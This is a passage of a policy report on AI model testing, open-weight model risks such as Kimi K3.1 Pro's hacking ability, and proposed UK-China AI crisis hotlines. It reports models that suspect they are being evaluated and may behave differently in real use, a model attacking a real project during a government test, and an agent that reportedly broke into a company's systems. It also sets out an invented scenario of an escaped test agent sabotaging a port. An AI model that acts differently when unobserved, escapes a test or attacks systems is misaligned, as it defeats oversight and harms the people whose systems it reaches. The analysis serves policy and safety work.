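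A company can limit that danger by choosing a few trusted people and agreeing in advance on what they may publish, but outsiders then cannot check the most important conclusions. For example, they could not check METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, because the company removed much of the evidence behind it.

Delay worries companies because a rival may release a similar model first. Trump applies the same argument to countries, saying that slowing American laboratories would hand China an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on the length of the test. AISI found that the two Chinese models it tested performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If every American developer waited three weeks for an outside test, each model would come out three weeks late, but the delays would not add up, because work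 on the next model could continue in the meantime. A four-month lead would shrink once, to a little over three months.

The actual delay could be shorter, since outside evaluators can work while the developer finishes its own tests. It would be longer if every country insisted on its own examination and they went one after another. Five governments taking three weeks each would then delay a model by about three and a half months, compared with three weeks if they worked at the same time or accepted one another's results. Joint work is practical, since AISI and its American counterpart tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024. The White House's request in September would have made the two countries test one after the other again.

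Sharing results does not settle who has the final say. A government may have its own reasons to test a foreign model. Britain could hardly accept a Chinese or even an American assurance about a model running in its benefits system without some way to check it, so AISI's staff would still need to repeat a sample of the tests.

### False assurance

A successful test can do harm if people treat it as a certificate of safety. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

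Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which weakens a clean result. AISI found that the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it believes that its actions have real consequences. The calculation about 300 clean runs assumed that the model would behave the same way in use as in the test, so it is too reassuring if that assumption is wrong.

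Narayan said that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" and that countries also had to harden their defences, according to Stan (2026), in *UK AI minister says AI testing is not enough, Fortune reports*. Testing is still useful, because a test that finds a dangerous ability gives strong evidence of danger, even though one that finds nothing gives only weak evidence of safety. Evaluators can show how limited a test was by publishing how long they had, which version they examined and what the developer refused to show them.

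In replays of the July incident, AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, which suggests that Anthropic had made some progress. The newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

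## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

"Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said in Doha, as Lin reported. "It is a one-way door." Her warning applies best to open-weight models, because developers lose most of their control once other people have copies. In autumn 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to make such a release safer by removing hacking material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, but the effect was modest. AISI then found that the model could attack a small company network about as well as a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld from the general public in June.

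### What a developer gives up

People use ChatGPT and Claude over the internet, while the models stay on computers that their developers control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy in private.

| Protection | Model on the developer's computers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer can see requests | The developer sees nothing |
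| Banning users | Possible | Impossible |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer can add or improve them at any time | The user can leave them out |
| Fixing a fault | One change reaches everyone | Only those who choose the new version get it |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can switch it off | Copies keep working |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Helps, though experts can get round it | Often easy to undo |
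| Dangerous material left out of training | Helps | Stays missing unless someone teaches it to the model |

Metreweli's statement is too broad because a developer can withdraw a hosted model, although nobody can take back an attack program that a customer has already written with it. A closed model can also become impossible to recall if its weights leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta's takedown notices could remove links but not the copies people already had.

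Licences offer little protection against criminals. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Moonshot can sue a business that breaks such terms, but it must first identify the violator.

A model's size is a better obstacle. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of a high-end gaming card. Most people who want to use the model will therefore rent chips or go to a hosting company, which can monitor and ban customers if it chooses to. But a government or a well-funded criminal group can buy its own machines.

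### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. During development, the company had noticed that further training kept making the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in both the general data used partway through training and the tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and the training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

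It then ran its own test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program with its defences on, and had three attempts to take control. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the version Moonshot released and 33.3% for the older K3.

Without the removal, the score would have been 57.2 points above K3's. The removal cut that lead by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It also doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which would matter more if attackers had to stop after three attempts.

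One likely reason for the small effect is that Moonshot started late. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it began with whatever K3 had already learned about security. Hacking also uses ordinary programming skills, such as working out why a program crashes, which helps in crashing it on purpose.

Leaving material out from the beginning seems to work better, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch without text on biological threats. The models remained poor at the subject even after substantial further training on it, and their other abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so a model that can search the web may find much of what its developer left out.

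The removal did little visible harm to the model's ordinary programming ability. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. The removal hurts defenders more, because Moonshot reduced the ability that would help a security team work out which patches are urgent.

Moonshot told Reuters that it aims not to publish weights that would advance the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a more definite commitment than most open-weight developers have made, but it sets no upper limit. As closed models get better at hacking, the rule allows open models to improve too, a few months later.

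### What AISI found

Three days after Metreweli's speech, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the model with one that Anthropic had launched in June. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that on a simulated small company network with antivirus software and other basic protections, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. In a harder version that begins outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model broke into Zero Energy, the range that OpenAI's Astra models had solved.

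AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but it used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it, and K3.1 Pro never refused. Each successful run cost about $42.

Anthropic lets only approved organisations use Mythos, but by November Moonshot's release had given anyone access to an ability that Anthropic had restricted in June. The comparison is limited because nobody was defending the networks, AISI had planted a way into the two that the models broke into, and ten attempts are too few to reveal a modest difference. AISI also did not test the ability to write programs that exploit particular flaws, which Moonshot had measured.

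### How widely people use open-weight models

Lin reports that Alibaba said in August its Qwen models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. That is about 16 million downloads a day, far too many for each to be a new user. A company's servers may fetch the same file every time they restart, and for any model family, many downloads are of small versions that pose little danger. Even so, the figure shows that a recall would be hopeless.

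A model's popularity does not necessarily reflect its ability. CAISI compared downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for open models, one month after each model was published. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

Hosting companies' traffic is a better measure of use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in August. That was twice the volume OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March.

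### How long defenders have

Open-weight models trail closed ones, so defenders have a period in which a new ability is available only in closed models, which have safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag using an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

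| Model | Developer's country | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

These figures show no steady trend, since the best open model of mid-2024 was about as close to the frontier as K3.1 Pro. The gap also grows between open-model releases. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared.

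Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

AISI's results on hacking give less reason to expect that. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so by December the gap had broadly held. On Raschka's general index, K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from September, but on AISI's networks it matched only one from June. It may have done worse on the networks partly because Moonshot removed security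 material.

OpenAI's Astra models came out in the autumn. With the same gap, a downloadable model would be able to break into Zero Energy in the first half of 2027, and AISI expects open-weight models to match the autumn's best closed models during 2027. An organisation with a six-month backlog of patches would not be ready.

### The case for open weights

Open weights let people use AI without sending their data to anyone. A hospital can analyse patients' records on its own machines, and a spy agency can do the same with reports it could never give to a commercial service. The developer cannot change or retire the copy these users depend on.

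Open-weight models appeal to governments partly because nobody can recall them. In September the White House asked American companies to keep new models from AISI, but it could not have removed an open-weight model that AISI had already copied. Companies also use national independence to sell these models. Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI. The Next Web reported in October that Mistral, a Paris company, had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, which gives European governments an option that is neither American nor Chinese.

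Competition lowers prices for attackers as well as other users. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated a cost of $6.12 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

Researchers can examine a downloaded model's internal workings, which some of AISI's own safety research requires. But the weights do not show how the developer made the model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can therefore test K3.1 Pro but cannot check what Moonshot removed from its training.

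Moonshot argues that open models also help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. In July, Hugging Face used open-weight models while fighting off a hacking attempt by OpenAI models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Mozilla, which itself makes open software, describes a Māori broadcaster building speech models and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on phones with no signal. Both use small or specialised models. A rule covering only the few most capable models would not affect them, so these examples are a good argument against a general ban but a weak one against restricting a future Kimi model.

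### The case for holding some models back

Because a developer can still publish a model later but cannot recall it once it is published, some delay is justified when nobody knows how dangerous the model is, especially if defenders can use the time to fix flaws.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) replies that the relevant risk is what a release adds to existing tools. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the hacking test, slightly more than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. A hacker who already had DeepSeek's model therefore gained little from Moonshot's. But each developer can make the same argument by pointing to the previous release, and the capabilities available to everyone still increase.

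The argument for restriction is stronger in biology than in hacking. Defenders can run an open model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds, so a given model becomes less dangerous as they install patches, but no patch can remove knowledge of how to make a biological weapon. AISI measured the gap only for hacking, and it may be different for biology.

A restriction in one country does little if developers elsewhere publish equally capable models. Raschka's figures suggest that if the United States alone had banned such releases, the best open model available in December would have been the same.

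### Who could test one before release

AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 before its weights came out, though they had no authority over the company. Moonshot made K3 available on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes tested the hosted version and published their results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a test range that simulates a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

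The test gave four days' warning, and the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed the institutes to run only some of their tests. For K3.1 Pro, the two launches were 12 days apart, and AISI published its results 34 days after the weights came out. A longer interval would give evaluators time to finish, and the developer could meanwhile earn money from its hosted service.

Users can modify an open-weight model after downloading it, so evaluators need to test more than the hosted version. They also need to find out how dangerous the model becomes once someone has removed its refusals or trained it on what the developer left out. To do that before release, they need the weights or the developer's help.

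Few governments can demand either. The EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source models but not for the most powerful ones, so the European Commission's powers would cover a model such as Large 4 if it counts as one of those. But ordering an open-weight model off the European market would not delete copies people have already downloaded. Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

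China has the most influence over the leading open-weight developers because most of them are Chinese. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities, Baptista reports. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, companies such as Moonshot might need official permission before releasing a model that is good at hacking. Chinese officials would then decide when to allow a release that cannot be reversed, and British evaluators would see the model beforehand only if Beijing agreed.

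## The call for AI crisis hotlines with China

The United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents ten weeks before Metreweli suggested that Britain and China could agree on hotlines too. Earlier hotlines helped hostile governments explain accidents and alarming military movements, but they failed when one side refused to answer, as China did in February 2023. A hotline between Britain and China would cost little and could prevent some dangerous mistakes, as long as the people at each end have the authority to act.

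### Her four points and what she left open

Metreweli said that Britain and China "need not agree on everything" but could agree on four things, in words that Lin quotes:

- "crisis hotlines"
- "incident reporting"
- "testing and evaluation"
- "a fundamental, shared understanding that humans, not algorithms, must remain in control"

Officials would use a hotline while an emergency was still going on, whereas an incident report can come later.

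She did not say whether the hotline would be Britain's alone or shared with its Western allies. Her words suggest a link between London and Beijing, but she also said that no country could handle the risks alone, which would fit a shared line. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported that Britain "plans" to set up hotlines with China, which goes further than she did.

She also did not say which British agency or department would answer the calls. The NCSC knows the most about cyberattacks, and AISI knows the most about models. The Foreign Office can speak for the government, and the Ministry of Defence can explain what a ship or drone is doing. MI6 has quiet channels to adversaries, which suit messages that neither government wants to acknowledge, but a Chinese engineer would probably hesitate to discuss a faulty server with a foreign spy service.

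The choice depends on which emergencies the line would cover, which she also left open. A hospital under attack by an AI agent, a stolen frontier model and a stray military drone could all qualify, but each would need different experts. She said "hotlines", so she may have had more than one in mind.

### How a hotline works

A crisis hotline needs more than a telephone number. Governments usually settle five things in advance:

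1. Each side names an office that is open day and night, and tells the other who works there.
2. The offices install compatible, secure equipment with a backup route, and test it often enough to find faults before a crisis.
3. They agree what a message should contain, such as what happened, when, and what the sender wants. Each side can write in its own language and leave the other to translate, so that nobody has to compose a sensitive message in a foreign language at speed.
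4. They set a deadline for a reply.
5. Each government decides what its duty officer may say or do without waking a minister.

The officer's authority matters most in a fast-moving cyberattack. An officer who can order a hosting company to disconnect a server could stop an attack within minutes, whereas one who can only forward messages might take a day. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes a similar point about the American talks with China. It argues that without agencies that can test models, define thresholds and authorise action, national leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

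### What earlier hotlines achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders could communicate. One of Nikita Khrushchev's messages during the crisis took about half a day to reach Washington and be decoded. The new link, which operators tested every hour, used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and left less room for misunderstanding.

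The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious use in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, by mistake, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why. Soviet commanders watching them on radar might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. An AI hotline could likewise let a government explain an action that looks hostile but has an innocent explanation.

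Leaders can also lie over a hotline. When President Jimmy Carter used the US-Soviet hotline in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed its leader.

In 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the idea to cyber security, agreeing on a secure voice line between senior officials and regular exchanges between technical teams. They also opened their nuclear risk reduction centres, which had handled arms-control messages since the 1980s, to questions about cyber incidents. This let them use an existing network with trained staff rather than build a new one that might sit unused.

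The Obama administration used the nuclear centres in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. American officials saw no attack on the vote itself, but Russia may never have planned one, and the emails its hackers had stolen were already public. A later channel between Russian and American cyber experts had a clearer result. In January 2022, after months of talks, Russia arrested members of REvil, a criminal group that had attacked American companies. The talks ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

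The United States and China have had a defence telephone line since 2008. It gives each side 48 hours to respond, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), first published by Al Jazeera. American officials have complained that sometimes nobody picks up. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down what Washington called a Chinese surveillance balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined.

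That refusal had little to do with equipment. China's defence ministry said that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Many American analysts believe Beijing thinks crisis lines encourage American forces to operate close to China, because the Americans can count on a call to defuse any incident. But senior officers have sometimes got through. General Mark Milley, America's top military officer, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack.

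### Incident reporting between governments

Governments already report some kinds of accidents to one another, and their system for nuclear accidents is a good model. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires a country to give early notice of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. Britain and China have both joined it.

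The Chernobyl model would be harder to apply to AI. Neighbouring countries can detect radiation even if a government hides an accident, but an AI failure may look like an ordinary computer fault. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Reporting every chatbot error would overwhelm officials, while reporting only deaths would leave out the near misses they could learn the most from.

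A hotline could build on domestic reporting rules, since a government can report only what it knows about. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious security breach within five. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. Britain and China could agree to pass on the few such reports that concern the other country.

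Britain would also have to report its own mistakes. In AISI's July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. If the project had belonged to a Chinese company, its staff would have seen an attack coming from a British government test and had no easy way to tell that it was an accident. In a similar failure, an OpenAI agent reportedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, cites that incident as a reason for the United States and China to keep talking.

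### AI talks with China since 2023

Britain invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although the former prime minister Liz Truss had asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. China joined Britain, the United States and 25 other countries in a declaration calling for cooperation on AI's risks. In Doha, Metreweli recalled the summit. Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) points out that the declaration was a statement of intent and did not include a hotline.

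The same month, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Fudan University. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials.

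Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the Americans treated the U.S.-China AI talks as a way to manage security risks, while China saw them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. If Beijing sees a hotline as a sign of good relations, it has a reason to stop answering when relations turn bad, just when the other side most needs it.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest existing agreement to Metreweli's principle of human control, but it does not cover conventional weapons, cyberattacks or the AI that might advise a leader during a nuclear crisis. Neither government can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. Britain has made a similar commitment about its own nuclear weapons, so it could reach the same agreement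 with China without changing its policy.

Britain's record since then has been mixed. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the joint declaration while Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text did not deal well enough with global governance and national security. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Britain and China had set up the Cyber Dialogue, a forum for security officials to discuss cyberattacks. The forum could become the basis for an AI hotline, since both sides would already know whom to call.

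### The channel Washington and Beijing agreed on

President Trump revived the American talks in 2026. Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that Trump and Xi agreed to a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May. Chen (2026) wrote in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the planned talks would be the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side.

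On 20 September, in New York, Bessent proposed a notification system to He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier. Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for incidents and hold more talks by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both. The agreement was one of the few concrete results of a summit that AFP's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) described as "short on breakthroughs".

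*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts on the agreement. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" and the American text to "SI incidents". The White House means the same technology, but Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". An official who read "super intelligence" literally could conclude that the channel was only for systems far more capable than people, and would then not use it if an ordinary agent shut down a power station.

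Definitions were a known difficulty, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, had expected the negotiators to start with basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

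Bessent had described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) lists quick warnings of serious incidents, ways to assess advanced models before deployment, and human oversight. These subjects cover all four of Metreweli's points, so she was asking Beijing to discuss with Britain what it was already discussing with the United States. This makes her proposal less original but more realistic.

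Britain has reasons to want its own hotline. It was not at the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump, Xi and Putin met. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Sputnik says they also agreed to pay attention to the security side of AI in certain fields.

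Decisions in Washington can also affect Britain directly. The Washington Examiner reported that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. British users would have lost both models because of a dispute that didn't involve their government.

### China's own proposals and its reaction

China has published several plans for governing AI, mostly about sharing the technology and giving every country a say. It launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai.

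At the Shanghai AI conference a year later, China presented an action plan on AI ethics that called for closer policy coordination, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. Asia Times reports that China also formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. These plans appeal to governments that feel left out by American and European rules, but they are not designed for emergencies.

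Xi endorsed the idea behind Metreweli's fourth point in September, when he said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). That statement is easy to agree with because it commits nobody to anything specific. Tsinghua CISS wrote that Beijing had not publicly set clear goals for its renewed talks with Washington, so the Americans had shaped much of the agenda. Some Chinese commentators also distrust Washington's motive. Asia Times cites claims in Chinese state media that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race.

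Chinese coverage of the Doha speech was favourable but selective. Guancha's headline was that China has an important voice in AI's future. Its article reported all four of the MI6 chief's points and her plea to engage with China, but left out her remark that China challenges British security. It quoted no response from a Chinese official.

A Chinese think tank helped to organise a panel on AI governance at the forum on the day she spoke. Xinhua reported that the think tank's founder, Wang Huiyao, called for more dialogue between countries, but the article did not mention her proposal. Friendly coverage does not commit Beijing to anything, so a better sign of interest would be for it to name an office the British could call.

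### A port that stops working

An invented case shows what a hotline could change. One morning in 2027, the cranes stop at a large British container port. An AI agent has got into the system that tracks the containers and is altering the records faster than staff can correct them. The port disconnects what it can. By 10:00 the NCSC has traced the agent to rented servers in southern China and identified the model as a Chinese open-weight one.

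Neither clue identifies the attacker. In this example the attack came from a company's escaped test agent, but the Chinese government, criminals who rented the servers, or a third country trying to frame China might also have been responsible.

| Time | Without a line | With a line |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The Foreign Office calls the Chinese embassy, which passes the question to Beijing | The duty officer sends Beijing the server addresses in an agreed format |
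| 10:15 | Nobody in Beijing with technical knowledge has seen the question | Beijing's duty officer confirms receipt and contacts the hosting company |
| 12:00 | The agent reaches a second port | The hosting company disconnects the servers and identifies the customer |
| 16:00 | News sites report a Chinese attack, and ministers consider disabling the servers from Britain | The company explains what its agent was doing, which helps the port repair its records |
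| Next day | Chinese officials discover a British intrusion into servers on their territory | Both governments confirm that it was an accident |

The hotline would help by letting Britain reach someone who can disconnect the servers before ministers feel they must act alone. It would not repair the port, and it would help less if the agent had already copied itself to servers in other countries. Britain would be unwise to wait for an answer before defending itself.

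If Beijing had ordered the attack, its officer could deny involvement and take the British message as a warning to delete the evidence. But the British would already have preserved the traces on the port's own machines, and would have lost little by asking.

### What each side could say

The two sides could exchange useful information without revealing much, because the recipient needs to know what to stop or check but rarely how the sender found out.

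| Emergency | What the sender could say | What the sender could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from servers in the other country | Time, damage, server addresses and samples of the agent's commands | How intelligence officers traced the servers |
| An agent that has escaped from a test | When it got out, what task it had and how to recognise it | The model's design and weights |
| Theft of a dangerous model | That the theft happened and what defenders should prepare for | How the thieves got in |
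| A drone that has gone off course | That it is unarmed, and where it is heading | Its mission and the range of its sensors |

The American encryption warning of 2 December was similar in that the NSA told owners which codes to replace but did not explain the weakness.

Even a careful message reveals something about Britain's defences. If Britain reports an intrusion 20 minutes after it began, China learns how quickly British defenders can detect one. Officials could leave out the time of detection, or let the NCSC report only what the victim had seen on its own network. They might not use the line at all for a covert operation that Britain would rather watch than stop.

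### Talking to a government that spies on Britain

Critics of the idea can point to MI5's warnings about China. The agency's director general, Ken McCallum, said in October 2025 that Chinese state actors threaten British security "every day" (Lawless, 2025, *UK's MI5 chief calls China a security threat*). He accused Beijing of backing cyber espionage, technology theft and secret interference in public life, and said MI5 had stopped a Chinese threat within the previous week.

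He spoke soon after a case collapsed against two men accused of spying for China, which both deny. Prosecutors blamed the government for refusing to testify that China had been a threat to national security at the time. China's embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

The British government says China has also broken an earlier promise. In 2015 the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking, but three years later Britain accused a group working for China's security ministry of doing that.

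Metreweli's predecessor, Richard Moore, favoured talking to China despite this. In a speech in Prague in July 2023, he said it was "absolutely necessary to engage with China", because no important international problem could be solved without it. The Record's *Head of MI6 warns that China is setting ‘data traps’ for partners* reports that he also accused Beijing of using deals with other countries to collect their citizens' data, and said MI6 devoted more resources to China than to any other subject. He praised the aims of China's draft AI rules and urged cooperation to make them "a reality, not a slogan".

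His claim about every important problem is too broad, but it applies well to AI emergencies. If an attack is coming from a server in China, only people in China can shut the server down lawfully and quickly. The 2015 agreement failed because it depended on Beijing giving up something valuable. A hotline would require much less, and governments need one most with countries they don't trust, because they already have direct contacts with their allies.

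Spying is a better argument against some of Metreweli's other points than against a hotline. Joint testing could show Chinese officials which attacks British experts can detect, and both sides might learn techniques useful for hacking. The two countries could limit that risk by comparing how well safeguards refuse dangerous requests and not testing how well models attack networks. A hotline can be useful even if the two countries never test a model together.

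### When nobody answers

China refused to talk after the balloon incident, which suggests that it might use silence as leverage again. It also cut off several military exchanges with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It restored them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. China could also stop answering an AI hotline with Britain for months because of an unrelated dispute.

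Regular use would make silence more costly, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in the port case British officials start with a 30% suspicion that Beijing ordered the attack. They expect a government that had nothing to do with it to cut off the servers within two hours 80% of the time, and a guilty one to do so 30% of the time, to look innocent. In 100 such cases, the figures would be:

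| | Servers cut off | No action |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing ordered the attack (30 cases) | 9 | 21 |
| Beijing did not (70 cases) | 56 | 14 |

If the servers go offline, the chance that Beijing is guilty falls from 30% to 9 in 65, or 14%. If nothing happens, it rises from 30% to 21 in 35, or 60%. An innocent Chinese government would therefore have a strong reason to act.

Now suppose Beijing often ignores the line, so that an innocent government acts only 30% of the time and a guilty one 20%. Silence would then raise British suspicion only from 30% to 33%, so Beijing could ignore the call without looking much guiltier.

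*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Its three authors work for the Institute for Security and Technology, which has an interest in the subject because it is developing its own crisis communication system, but the calculation supports their argument. Technical staff could exchange a test message every day and a minor report every month. They may also find it easier than defence ministers to keep talking during a political dispute, because less prestige is at stake in sharing a server address than in a call between ministers.

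### Slow attribution

Identifying who carried out a cyberattack often takes months. The WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, but Britain and the United States did not formally blame North Korea until December. AI agents could make attackers harder to identify, because many attackers can use the same open-weight model and leave similar traces.

A hotline could be useful even in the first hours, though some people conclude it would be pointless then because officials don't know whom to call. In the port case, the British only had to know where the servers were. A duty officer can report an attack from a particular address without accusing the government of the country it is in. Accusing Beijing too early could make it defensive and reluctant to help, so the agreed message format should separate what the sender has observed from whom the sender suspects.

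The hotline would still be of little use when investigators cannot trace an incident's source, or when they trace it to a dozen countries at once. In those cases, Britain would do better to warn every national cyber agency through the networks they already use.

### Whether Washington would object

The United States could hardly object to the principle of a British line after agreeing to one of its own. There is also a precedent, because Britain arranged a direct link with Moscow in 1967, four years after the United States did, and the two links existed side by side.

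Washington might object to what Britain said on such a hotline. Much of Britain's intelligence on China comes from American agencies, which expect to approve any sharing with outsiders. The most advanced models are also American, and in September the White House showed it was willing to restrict even AISI's access to them. If British testers found that an American model could escape its controls, Washington would probably want to decide what Beijing was told and when.

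Separate lines can also produce conflicting messages. If London told Beijing that an incident was an accident while Washington called it an attack, Chinese officials might believe the version that suited them. The two allies could agree to share each message before sending it, but the port would keep losing containers while they did. Under a better rule, Britain could send basic facts about attacks on its own systems at once, but would consult Washington before adding anything from American intelligence or an American laboratory.

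## Britain's G20 plan and the King's principles for AI

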